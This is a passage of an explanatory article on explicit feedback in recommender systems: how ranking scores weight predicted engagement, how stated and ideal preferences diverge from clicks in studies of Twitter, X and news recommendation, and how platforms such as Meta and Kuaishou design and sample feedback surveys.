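# Explicit user feedback in recommender systems: asking people what they want and how they are

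## What counts as explicit feedback to a recommender system?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, such as the posts in a social media feed, the videos on a home page or the products in an online shop. Unlike a search engine, it needs no query. Most recommenders work from behaviour. They record what people click, watch, like and share, predict what each person will do next, and put the items that person is most likely to engage with on top.

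Explicit feedback is anything a user deliberately tells the system about an item, the feed or their own experience. Examples include tapping "not interested", answering a survey question, muting a word and typing a request for fewer videos about politics. Watching a video for three minutes is implicit feedback, because the viewer did not mean it as a message. Explicit feedback usually supplements behavioural data rather than replacing it.

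### How a feed comes about

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2023), a survey by academics and staff of companies such as Meta, Google and Spotify, describes the rough sequence that most large recommenders follow. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. When a user opens the app, a fast and fairly crude step called candidate generation cuts a stock of possibly billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand that might suit that person. A more careful model then scores each candidate. In the last step, re-ranking, the software compares the top items with one another, for example to keep five posts on the same topic from appearing in a row.

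The score is where most of the argument about feeds takes place. For each candidate, the model predicts how likely the user is to click, comment, share and so on. Engineers give each of these behaviours a weight, and the ranking score is the sum of weights times predictions:

score = (weight₁ × prediction₁) + (weight₂ × prediction₂) + …

Suppose a click has weight 1 and a comment has weight 5. The model gives post A a 30 per cent chance of a click and a 5 per cent chance of a comment, so A scores 1 × 0.30 + 5 × 0.05 = 0.55. Post B has a 20 per cent chance of a click and a 2 per cent chance of a comment, so it scores 1 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.30 and ranks below A. B would tie with A if its chance of a comment rose to 7 per cent, whether those comments would be thanks or abuse.

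The sum used in a real feed is longer but has the same form. X, formerly Twitter, released the source code of its feed on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). According to X's documentation, the feed draws on posts from accounts the user follows and posts from everywhere else, and ranks both with one model. Commenting on the code, codepointer, in *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, counts eighteen predicted probabilities and one further metric in the sum. Four of the weights are negative, so a post loses points if the user seems likely to block its author. If blocking had a weight of −20 (an invented figure) in the example above, and the chance of a block were 2 per cent for A and zero for B, A's score would fall by 0.40, to 0.15, and B would come first.

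When a recommender ranks posts by a weighted sum of predictions, a high enough value for one can make up for a low value for any other. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) calls this engagement fungibility and works it out for X, with weights of 0.5 on a like and 13.5 on a reply. One percentage point of reply probability is then worth 27 points of like probability. The paper classes likes as quick reactions and replies as slow, reflective ones. That may be wrong for replies to political posts, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on it. The same tradeoff would apply to survey answers. If a platform adds a term for "this user would say the post was worth their time", a post with enough predicted clicks can still outrank others despite a very low survey prediction.

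Recommender systems can also use explicit feedback outside the sum. A block or a mute can remove candidates before the ranking starts. Past answers and settings can be inputs to the predictions, alongside click history. Staff can also use the answers only to decide whether to keep a new version of the feed.

### Six kinds of signal

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) offers the most useful scheme for sorting all this. It divides the metrics that platforms use into six kinds. The last column of the table shows whether each kind meets the definition of explicit feedback given above.

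| Signal | What it is | Examples | Explicit feedback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | Whether a user actively chooses to come back | Daily or monthly active users, sessions | No |
| Engagement | An action a user takes on an item | Click, like, comment, share, watch time | Mostly not |
| Quality metric | A score for the item itself, whoever the viewer is | Toxicity, spam, informativeness | Only if it averages users' survey answers |
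| Item-level survey | An answer to a question about one item | "Is this item worth your time?" | Yes |
| User-level survey | An answer about the platform as a whole, or about the user's own attitudes or life | Satisfaction, harassment in the past week, wellbeing | Yes |
| User control | A button or setting that changes what the user sees later | Follow, block, "see less like this", mute a term | Yes |

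Likes are hard to classify. People press the button on purpose, usually to show that they favour a post. Cunningham and colleagues still count likes as engagement because, unlike controls, they don't directly change what appears in the feed, and because they are social, since other users can see them. Stray and colleagues instead group likes and dislikes with survey answers as "feedback", on a continuous spectrum from implicit to explicit.

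The first classification seems better for social media, because a like is partly a message to the person who posted. Someone who likes a cousin's wedding photo is congratulating the cousin, and may not want to see more wedding photos. Only the listener sees a thumbs-down on a music service, so it is much closer to a control. Even a sincere like is hard to interpret. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, someone who likes a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys may care about the awards, the artist or the dress.

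Surveys and controls can also look identical on the screen, and platforms have used the words "see more" and "see less" for both. The difference is that survey questions appear for only a small random sample of users and items, whereas a control is always available to anyone who wants to use it. Controls therefore over-represent people who like using them, and some users use them strategically, for instance by reporting a rival's posts to get them ranked lower. Random sampling avoids much of this but yields very little data. It also doesn't remove the problem entirely, because people who answer may still differ from those who scroll past the question.

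*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* is also the source of much of what the public knows about how platforms use these signals. The organisers drafted 20 propositions, then spent one eight-hour day discussing and refining them with 18 participants from seven large platforms, three universities and one institute, including former employees of an eighth platform. All the authors reviewed the text, and the organisers made the editorial decisions.

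That makes the paper a good record of what practitioners could agree on, but a poor substitute for published experiments. When it reports that "multiple platforms" saw an effect, readers can't check which ones, how large the effect was, or how many other platforms looked for it and found nothing. Much of the public evidence it cites comes from leaked internal Facebook documents. The platforms were probably not typical either, since a firm that sends staff to a workshop on non-engagement signals presumably has some interest in them. Five of the seven said they already used item-level surveys, whereas the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, judges the use of surveys as signals for recommendation to be "far from pervasive". The authors are open about such gaps. Several platforms told them that predicted survey answers correlated with long-term retention,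 and they add that they know of no clear public evidence for this.

### Four levels of objective

"Platforms maximise engagement" can mean several things, and so can "we listen to our users". Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a company can pursue a metric:

- The topline objective is a goal for a team or the whole company, such as revenue or daily active users.
- The holdback objective is a team's target over six to twelve months. The team measures it against a holdout, a randomly chosen group of users who did not get its changes.
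- The launch objective is what staff look at in an A/B test, usually of one or two weeks, when they decide whether to release a single change.
- The value function objective is a term in the ranking score, such as the predicted probability of a click.

A company that asks users "Was this post worth your time?" could report the average answer to its board, set a team the task of raising it over a year, refuse to launch changes that lower it, or predict the answer for every post and give that prediction a weight in the ranking. Only the last use directly moves posts up and down. A company that only reports the average can truthfully say that it measures what users value without changing its feed. User-level surveys are poorly suited to ranking individual posts, because an answer about the past month does not belong to any particular post and engineers have no obvious way to turn it into a prediction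 for each candidate.

Distinguishing these levels also narrows a long-running dispute about platforms' motives. Critics charge platforms with optimising for engagement. Writing in Lawfare, a group who have spent two decades working in and studying large platforms reply that this misdescribes what companies want, and that firms that hope to last must think more broadly about the health of the platform. Probably the best short reconciliation is in *Ranking by engagement*, where Cunningham (2023) argues that platforms rank mainly by predicted engagement because doing so makes users come back. On that account, the critics are right about the bottom level and the insiders are right about the top one. This is a weak defence of the platforms, though, because retention is still behaviour, and people return every day to things they would like to give up.

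Metrics at different levels can also conflict. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms in its score. The terms against clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements had the largest effects. After a month these users were more active on most measures, with impressions up around 0.4 per cent, but after two years they were less active than everybody else. A two-week launch test would presumably have favoured dropping the quality terms, even though doing so eventually reduced activity.

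### From star ratings to behavioural data

Asking users is the older method. Modern recommenders descend from the collaborative filtering systems of the 1990s, which predicted a person's taste from the ratings of people with similar taste. The high point of that approach was the Netflix Prize, which ran from 2006 to 2009. It offered a million dollars to the first team to predict customers' star ratings 10 per cent more accurately than Netflix's own system. Customers had deliberately entered all the ratings that the contestants had to predict.

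Behavioural data then displaced ratings. Rating takes effort, so most people rate very little, while clicks and viewing times are recorded without any extra effort. In many practical applications, users also responded better to recommendations based on behaviour. Xavier Amatriain, who had worked on recommendations at Netflix, concluded that implicit signals beat explicit ones "almost always". This is partly circular, because if a company judges its recommender by whether people click and watch, past clicks and watching are bound to look like excellent data.

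Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016) quote Amatriain's phrase in *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, where they set out to explore the exceptions to "almost always". They use "behaviorism" for three habits that were by then normal in the field: preferring implicit feedback to ratings, evaluating systems by user activity without asking users about their experience, and ignoring what people say when it conflicts with what they do.

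Their first argument is about respect. Any recommender embodies somebody's values, most visibly in the metric its makers optimise, and users who have no way to respond can only take or leave the result. Their second argument is practical and starts from an example that Neil Hunt, then head of product at Netflix, gave in a 2014 talk. Netflix's key metric was whether people watched. That metric cannot distinguish a customer who gets a great deal out of the service from one who neglects the rest of life for it, because both watch a lot.

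Ekstrand and Willemsen then consider users who say one thing and do another, such as someone who asks for healthy recipes but clicks on cake. Perhaps the user does not understand their own desires, in which case the recommender would do well to ignore what they say and follow their behaviour. Or the user is unhappy with the behaviour and may want to change it, in which case recommendations based on past behaviour will entrench it. The click log looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires asking the user.

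Ekstrand and Willemsen's paper offers modest evidence because it is a position paper and cites few systems in which asking users improved the recommendations. One is Buzzr, a news recommender that gave more useful suggestions when it took account of the feeds users subscribed to. Ekstrand and Willemsen also concede that behavioural data are valuable, that A/B tests are welcome, and that users may not know what they want before they see it. They want expressed desires to count alongside behaviour and expert judgement.

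### Liking, considered preference and wellbeing

A platform that asks users for feedback must choose what to ask about. It can ask about their enjoyment of an item in the moment, their considered preferences (what they would endorse after reflection), or their wellbeing (how their lives are going for them). These often coincide, which is why the phrase "what users want" usually goes unquestioned, but they can also differ completely.

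Ranking posts by momentary liking, by considered preference and by wellbeing can put a different post first each time. For example, a woman whose home country is at war opens her feed after work, and it could show her a comedian's clip, a long report from the front or a friend's invitation to a Sunday walk. She would enjoy the clip most while it lasted. If somebody asked her on a quiet morning what she wants her feed to show her, she would choose the report, even knowing she would lose a night's sleep over it, because she thinks she owes it to the people there to know what is happening. The invitation would do the most for her wellbeing, since she has seen hardly anyone for weeks.

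She cares about something besides her own wellbeing. She is not confused, addicted or badly informed, so a platform could not close the gap by giving her better information or more time to think.

It is hard to word a question that measures only momentary liking, considered preference or wellbeing. "Did you enjoy this?" comes fairly close to measuring momentary liking. "Do you want to see more like this?" sounds like a question about considered preference, but a user who answers it halfway through a scroll may only be reporting that she is amused. People's answers are evidence, sometimes weak, of what they would endorse on reflection. To assess wellbeing, researchers ask people how far they agree with statements such as "The conditions of my life are excellent", but Stray and colleagues note that there is little consensus even on how to define wellbeing. Behaviour is no more reliable a guide.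 In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) found that Twitter's engagement-based ranking amplified hostile posts that users said made them feel worse.

Stray and colleagues raise a harder case, in which a clear request does not settle what the platform should do. Suppose a platform can infer that a user has an eating disorder, research indicates that diet videos lead to bad outcomes for such people, and the user asks for diet videos. Is it reasonable, or even obligatory, to refuse the request? One can reply that the illness has shaped the request, so it is not a considered preference. That may well be right here, but a platform that reasons this way needs some way to limit when it does so. Otherwise, it could equally decide that the woman in the earlier example would be better off without news of the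 war.

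## Do people engage with what they would choose on reflection?

If people mostly clicked on and watched what they would choose on reflection, ranking by engagement would already serve their considered preferences, and surveys would add little. Most people can think of exceptions in their own behavior, but it is less obvious where those exceptions are concentrated or whether a platform could detect them in its logs.

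### Two systems, one user

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest has eaten nearly all of the chips before noticing. The host cannot tell from the nearly empty bowl whether the guest loves chips and would like more, or hopes the host will move the bowl away.

They turn this into a mathematical model of a feed. They assume the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, so anything that goes wrong in the model comes from misreading behaviour, not from pursuing advertising revenue.

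The user in the model looks at one item after another, and two systems share control of what happens next. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 looks ahead, and the paper treats its preferences as the user's actual ones. If an item appeals to system 1, the user moves on to the next item automatically. If it doesn't, system 2 decides whether to stay or leave. System 2 also decides whether to open the app in the first place. Four quantities govern the result:

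- v̄ is the average value of an item to system 2, for as long as system 2 is still interested.
- W is the value of what the user could be doing elsewhere in the time that one item takes.
- q, the "span", is the probability after each item that system 2 still wants to continue. With probability 1 − q it is done, and further items are worth nothing to it.
- p, the "moreishness", is the probability that an item appeals to system 1 and so carries the user on to the next one.

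A session then has two phases. In the first, the user is still getting something out of the feed. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v̄ − W. In the second phase the user has had enough but keeps scrolling anyway. That lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W, the value of the time. Adding the phases together gives:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

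utility = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second sum is negative, the user, deciding with system 2, anticipates this and never opens the app, so session length and utility are both zero.

Suppose an item is worth 2 (v̄ = 2), the time it takes is worth 1 (W = 1), and q is 0.8. The user then wants five items per session and gains 1 from each. The table shows what happens if the platform picks increasingly moreish items and nothing else changes.

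| Moreishness (p) | Items the user wants | Items the user sees | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

Engineers who watched only session length would see it double, and each step would look like an improvement until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

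Now suppose the platform leaves p at zero and raises q from 0.8 to 0.875 by finding items that hold the user's considered interest for longer. Sessions again grow from five items to eight, but utility rises from 5 to 8. The platform therefore can't tell from session length alone whether an eight-item session has a utility of 2 or 8.

### When longer sessions are a good sign

Removing everything moreish could leave users worse off. Things that are hard to put down are often good, and in the model a platform may be unable to raise value without raising moreishness too. Suppose v̄ in the example rises in step with p, from 2 when p is zero towards 3 as p approaches 1. Utility then climbs from 5 to about 6.5 at p ≈ 0.55, and falls after that. A platform that maximised session length would continue to p ≈ 0.9, where the user sees between 14 and 15 items and gets no net utility from the visit.

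Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the feed with the longest sessions is worse for the user than the best available feed, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span but a lower value. The second case can arise even for a user with no impulses. Someone who wants to fix a tap might watch a short tutorial (value v̄ = 4, span q = 0.5), which takes two items on average and yields a utility of 6. A padded series on the same repair (v̄ = 2, q = 0.8) takes five items on average and yields 5, so the padding improves the engagement figures but leaves the viewer worse off.

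Engagement is a good guide, then, if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. The paper puts a number on "good". Suppose that p never exceeds α, and that v̄ always lies within β of some typical value v₀. By maximising session length instead of utility, the platform costs the user at most

2β × (session length in the best feed) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

If α and β are both 0.05, v₀ is 2, W is 1 and the best feed has five items, the loss is at most about 0.6 out of a utility of roughly 5. A library of lectures on one subject might meet these conditions, but a feed that mixes news of a friend's illness, football clips and strangers arguing about immigration almost certainly fails the second condition.

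The model shows that engagement can mislead even a well-meaning platform, but it includes no data on how often this happens. It also assumes, though people dispute this, that the forward-looking self's preferences are the ones that count.

### How large is the gap?

The largest differences between what a feed promotes and what people say they want seem to be in politics. Milli and colleagues audited Twitter in February 2023 by recruiting 806 American users to install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in each person's engagement-ranked timeline. The researchers also fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts that the person followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like each one when they used Twitter.

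Overall, people rated the engagement-ranked tweets 0.06 standard deviations (SD, the usual spread of a measure) higher than the chronological ones. But they rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 SD lower than the chronological ones, and those tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 SD. Both differences in preference are small. The study supports the narrow claim that engagement ranking picks political tweets people like less, but not the popular idea that it fills feeds with things people don't want.

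Milli and colleagues then simulated a third timeline from the same answers. They scored each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept each user's ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty. Compared with the engagement-ranked timeline, this stated-preference timeline contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and fewer partisan or hostile tweets.

The drawback of this improvement was that partisanship fell almost entirely because tweets from the other political side disappeared. Hostility fell because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and readers' exposure to their own side did not increase, so the drawback may be avoidable. But this analysis was exploratory, and the engagement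 algorithm had picked about half the tweets in the pool. Users might welcome civil posts from opponents if the pool contained more of them.

The audit compared Twitter's ranking with people's answers but did not track what those people clicked. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) come closer to individual behaviour in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They asked 715 American users of X about their basic values, such as caring, tradition and achievement, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. Users' values matched those in posts from accounts they followed fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation between users' values and those the algorithm amplified was −0.15.

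Their data on engagement suggest a reason. The values in posts that people liked and reposted correlated with their stated values, at between 0.22 and 0.41 depending on the action and the person's party. For replies, the correlation was 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats. People apparently reply in order to argue, and the heavy weight that X has put on replies would then show them more of the posts they argue with. If that explanation is right, a good part of the gap comes from replies and the weight X has given them. It needs more testing, because the researchers recorded only 961 engagements with labelled values, from 149 people. Replies made up 6.8 per cent of engagements, and if that share holds for the 961, the result on replies is based on about 65 of them.

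### Enjoyment and time well spent

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) changed what people saw, which neither Twitter study did. Their paper, *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, reports an online experiment, not a test on a live platform. They first asked 898 people two questions about 52 posts linking to news articles: "How much do you ACTUALLY want to read this article?" and "How much would you IDEALLY want to read this article?" They used the answers to train one set of models to predict actual preferences and another to predict ideal ones.

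In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants rated 42 of the posts. Each then received a recommendation for one of ten further articles, chosen to fit their predicted actual preference, to fit their predicted ideal preference, or at random. Both kinds of personalised recommendation beat random ones on every measure. The researchers compared the two kinds using the 2,504 participants for whom the models had picked two different articles.

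| Outcome | Fitted to actual preference | Fitted to ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (1–7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt their time was well spent (1–7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt better off after reading (1–7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Would pay for the service, per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |
| Would use the service again (1–7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

The ideal-preference models recommended personal finance tips more often, while the actual-preference models more often recommended an article about a paternity scandal. People chose the scandal article and enjoyed it, but thought less of it afterwards. Everyone had to read the recommended article whether or not they had chosen it, so differences in who read it can't fully explain the lower ratings.

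The experiment is probably the best direct evidence that a recommender can serve either actual or ideal preferences, but it provides little evidence of how often the two conflict. The researchers picked the ten candidate articles partly because those articles produced large differences between actual and ideal preferences. Even so, if random assignment put about two thirds of participants in the two personalised groups, the models picked the same article for around four in ten of the participants in those groups.

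The "actual" preferences are also self-reports, so the experiment compares two kinds of answer rather than comparing answers with years of clicks. The difference of 35 cents a month comes from a hypothetical question about payment, and the researchers capped the answers at $15. Each person read only one article, and people might tire of a feed full of worthy articles by the second week.

### Asking people to build a feed

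People can recognise the conflict in themselves when someone points it out. For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 American social media users under 25. Before the interviews, participants spent one minute scrolling through a mock feed of eight posts and reacting as they normally would. They then saw eight other posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them, according to how much similar content they wanted in their ideal feed. They gave far more coins to reliable sources than to unreliable ones, but had engaged with both about equally in the mock feed.

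This study can't be used to estimate how common such a gap is, because Kim and colleagues excluded the four people who showed none in order to hear the others explain theirs. Their test for a gap was also lenient. Someone counted as having one if they engaged with low-quality news after giving that type of content one coin or less. But ten coins spread evenly over eight posts is only 1.25 each, so a person who gave a post one coin may have been happy to see it.

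The interviews are more informative about what people mean by a better feed. Each participant chose one of three fictional users (a liberal activist, an undecided free thinker or a young conservative) and arranged posts from a set of 15 into a feed for that person. Most put trustworthy and politically varied sources near the top. The participants' feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement even less than randomly shuffled feeds did. They were also about as politically mixed as the engagement ranking, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign that stated preferences need not lead to echo chambers.

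This is hard to reconcile with the Twitter simulation, in which opponents' posts disappeared, but the tasks differed. Twitter users said what they wanted to see, while the interviewees decided what someone else ought to see, and it is easy to say that a stranger should see opposing views.

Four of the 20 produced something close to the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, because they imagined themselves as the company and wanted to keep people on the site. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but didn't know which news outlets were reliable.

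### Do people want what they say they want?

Economists have traditionally distrusted the step from "people say they want something else" to "people want something else". As Milli and colleagues note, economists usually give revealed preferences priority over stated ones, because stated preferences may fail to predict behaviour and respondents may pick up cues about what the researcher hopes to hear.

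Survey respondents may say they want more fact-checked reporting partly to look good to the researcher. Kim and colleagues used fictional users partly to reduce this pressure, since nobody had to defend their own feed. But asking what a stranger should see is different from asking what respondents want for themselves, as the opposing views they prescribed for the fictional users suggest.

The other studies contain some evidence that vanity isn't the whole story. Participants in the news experiment readily admitted to enjoying the articles that they thought less of. Twitter users who were mainly trying to look good would presumably have disowned the tweets attacking their opponents, and on the whole they didn't. (Among people who share one's politics, of course, attacking the other side may be quite respectable.)

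People may also have poor insight into their own choices. They are often bad at explaining why they clicked on something, and worse at predicting what will please them next month. Questions about a particular tweet or a just-finished article require less prediction, so poor insight should affect the answers less, but people may still answer without reflecting. Someone paid to answer the same questions about twenty tweets may give them no more thought than she gives her feed. She may also be in an unusual state when she answers. At a desk in the morning, for example, she may underrate how much she needs something silly at the end of the day. Several of Kim's interviewees doubted that users have settled preferences at all. One thought that many users don't have strong preferences, and another that preferences change from day to day.

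A user may reply to a post she finds repellent because she thinks somebody should answer it. She may fully endorse having replied and still not want more posts like it. Researchers would misread her if they took the reply as a sign of weak will. The mistake is the platform's, because it treats her reply as a request for more of the same.

Aspirations that people never act on seem to me to be beyond the reach of a better-worded question.

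Khambatta and colleagues describe an ideal preference as one that a person desires to hold, but the person may never come to hold it. Someone can sincerely wish to be a person who reads long articles on pension reform and still skip every one for ten years. If a platform keeps showing them to her, she gets a dull feed and learns nothing about pensions. After enough skipping, her behaviour is decent evidence that she doesn't want the articles much.

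Continued scrolling doesn't prove that a user has no real preference for stopping, because in the Kleinberg model users with that preference also carry on scrolling. Better evidence would come from what people give up for their aspirations, such as money or an evening on their favourite app. The news experiment provides tentative evidence. Among people who had declined the recommended article but then had to read it, those whose recommendation was based on their ideal preferences said they were more likely to read similar articles in future. The researchers had not predicted this result, the statistical evidence was borderline, and nobody checked whether these people went on to read any such articles.

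### Using answers alongside behaviour

The usual reply to these doubts is that no one needs to trust stated preferences completely. Milli and colleagues say that the choice between the two kinds of preference is "not an either-or". Clicks and answers are both imperfect measurements, but they tend to err in different ways, because clicks overstate people's interest in what is hard to resist and answers overstate their interest in what is admirable. If a user watches cookery videos to the end and also says she wants more of them, a platform can be fairly confident that she does.

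This reply works only if clicks and survey answers have different errors. A bias in favour of one's own political side can affect both, and averaging them won't remove it. Surveys also have wording and non-response problems that more behavioural data won't fix.

A platform can use survey answers to decide how far to trust behaviour. Milli and colleagues describe an earlier method that uses passive engagement only to the extent that it is consistent with users' stated preferences and predicts them. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using a small number of survey answers to find out which content is like salad, where changes that raise engagement also raise satisfaction, and which is like chips, where they lower it. The platform can go on using its plentiful behavioural data for the first type, but should rely on engagement less for the second. Politics seems an obvious place to start, since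 in the Twitter results engagement ranking did slightly better than chronological order overall but worse on politics.

In the model, if reported satisfaction rises with session length up to a point and then declines, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. A platform could also ask how long people want to spend and compare the answer with how long they do spend. In the earlier example with p at 0.75, the user wants five items and sees eight, and the three extra items are a sign that the content is moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against making this difference a target, because it is zero for a user who never opens the app.

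Platforms can test for impulsive use without asking users questions, for example by showing a reminder to take a break. The reminder gives people a chance to use system 2 to decide whether to continue. If many leave as soon as it appears, they were probably scrolling on impulse, whereas those who carry on probably still wanted to be there.

### Reading reflection from return visits

Return visits might reveal considered preferences without a survey, because opening an app the next day may take a decision that scrolling to the next video does not. *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), by Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, builds on this idea. As Milli and colleagues summarise it, the method judges whether a platform's recommendations fit users' deeper, reflective preferences by modelling when those users return. It uses a temporal point process, a statistical model of when events happen.

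*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) presents an older model of the same family, in which visits can carry information about value. The rate at which a user interacts with the system rises when the utility of what she has just consumed exceeds a natural rate of decay, and falls when it doesn't. On its own, this rule would make a user of a good recommender visit more and more often without limit, so the model also includes the user's interest, which declines with prolonged use.

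The Kleinberg model gives a further reason to count visits as well as minutes. Take the earlier feed, with v̄ at 2 and q at 0.8, and suppose that half of its users have slightly better things to do, so that W is 1.3 for them and 1 for the rest. When p is zero, everyone visits and sees five items on average. If the platform raises p to 0.75, the busier half stay away because they would lose by visiting, while the others see eight items on average. Average session length rises from five items to eight among visitors but falls from five to four across all users, so a team that measured only visitors would see the change as an improvement.

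This is an advantage over session length, and platforms can measure return visits for every user, including those who never answer a survey. But the inference assumes that people open the app on reflection, and they also return because of notifications, habit or a family group chat. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out habits, and that a link from a friend can draw someone into a session before system 2 can reject it. A platform might try to separate these cases by timing, assuming that someone who reopens an app within a few minutes of closing it probably hasn't reflected much.

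Even a considered decision to return shows only that the user prefers the visit to the alternatives. The user in the table who sees eight items and gets a utility of 2 will keep coming back, although a different feed would give her 5. Return visits are also hard to attribute to particular posts, since a person who comes back on Thursday may be responding to any of the fifty she saw on Wednesday. And to trust its estimate of which visits were reflective, a company would need to check it against other evidence, most obviously some users' own answers.

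## How does a survey about one post become part of the ranking?

A survey answer comes from one person about one post they have already seen. To rank posts, a platform has to predict how that person, and everyone who never answers surveys, would rate posts they haven't seen yet. To do this, platforms survey a small random sample of users, train a model on the answers, and give its predictions a weight in the ranking score alongside predictions of clicks and comments.

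In 2019, YouTube engineers described a neural network that predicted survey responses for use in ranking. Cunningham and colleagues report that in 2021 the company explained that it had trained a model to predict how everyone would respond. Facebook has described models that predict whether a user would call a post inspirational or worth their time, and Instagram predicts whether people would find a video entertaining or funny. Pinterest asks its users what they find helpful, beautiful or inspiring. According to Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?*, Pinterest trains the models behind its home feed, search and related pins on the answers, though the article gives no results. The most detailed recent accounts come from staff at Meta, TikTok and Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company.

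### Choosing the question

Small changes in a survey question's wording can change which posts rank higher. Several participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues organised had often found clear differences between asking users whether a post makes them angry and asking whether it would anger other people. Survey researchers have long asked about other people because respondents will attribute to others a feeling they don't want to admit to. But the answers also reflect respondents' beliefs about other people. Someone who enjoys a spiteful joke about a politician might answer no to the first question and yes to the second. If the platform lowers posts that it predicts will cause anger, the joke would rank much lower with a model trained on answers to the second question than with one trained on answers to the first.

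Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance*, compared three questions on a video feed at Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram. They collected between 58,872 and 76,263 answers to each question in 18 countries:

- whether the video was worth the user's time
- how closely it matched the user's interests
- how likely the user was to come back to the platform for similar posts

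People's average answers to the question about returning correlated at 0.63 with their answers about time well spent and at 0.58 with their answers about interests, so the questions overlap but are not interchangeable. The overlap also depended on the subject. Answers about returning were closer to those about time well spent for motivation, learning and DIY, and to those about interests for celebrities, technology and fashion.

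The researchers then tested whether each answer helped predict if a user would return the next day. A model using only behaviour and background data was right 78 per cent of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83 per cent, while neither of the other two answers made a significant difference.

Bakhshi and colleagues treat this as a reason to prefer the question about returning. That makes sense if the aim is to forecast visits, but the question asks people to predict their own behaviour, and they can expect to return without wanting to. A woman who wishes she would stop watching videos of strangers' arguments, but knows she won't, should answer "very likely". Some of the improvement may also have nothing to do with the video. People who are attached to an app will probably say they'll return regardless of what they have just watched, so their answers help to predict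 their next visit but not to choose between two videos for them.

Another problem is that most people give high marks. Workshop participants said it was hard to get any answer other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, because "worth your time" is a low bar. The variance of a yes-or-no answer is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 when half of all answers are yes, but only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 when 90 per cent are, which gives the model much less to learn from. YouTube dealt with this by offering more grades of praise. One of its surveys offered "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding", so viewers with mild praise had to choose an answer near the bottom.

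Staff may also pick a question because it supports something they already want to do. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial intervention. Facebook asked users whether posts were "good for the world". Former employees claimed that the company chose this question because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. An internal document described the question's purpose as supporting models that would demote posts.

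Checking a new question against existing measures is legitimate in itself. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, do something similar with Kuaishou's question, "Are you satisfied with this video?" They show that people who answered "dissatisfied" had also engaged less than usual with the video, and take this as evidence that the answers are valid. But a question that always agreed with an existing measure would add nothing to it, except perhaps the appearance of public support. The "good for the world" question did add something to engagement data, because Facebook found in 2020 that posts with very high reach, especially the top one or two per cent, were less likely than average to be rated "good for the world" and more likely to be rated "bad for the world". It would be suspicious if a company tried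 twenty wordings, kept the one that agreed with its policy, and then announced that users had asked for the policy. Publishing the other nineteen wordings would largely solve this.

### Whom to ask, and when

Zhang, Shi and colleagues at Renmin University of China and Kuaishou argue in *SAQRec* (2024) that surveys have two advantages over the like button. Surveys offer a negative answer as prominently as a positive one, and users can't see how others have answered, so other people's answers don't influence theirs.

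Surveys about single posts produce very few answers. Kuaishou shows its survey on about 0.5 per cent of video views, and fewer than 2 per cent of those surveys get a response, which works out to fewer than one answer per 10,000 views. At that rate, a platform with a billion views a day would still collect up to 100,000 answers, but most users would contribute none.

Platforms also have to decide which views can trigger a survey. Kuaishou asks only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video, so that they have seen enough to judge it. This excludes most of the videos that people abandon at once, which are probably the ones they like least. In the study at Meta, the survey could appear after any video, including one the user had skipped, with a playable thumbnail as a reminder. That sample is more representative of the videos that have to be ranked, although an opinion based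 on two seconds of video isn't very informative. I think representativeness matters more here, because the model has to rank videos the user hasn't seen.

### Correcting for who answers

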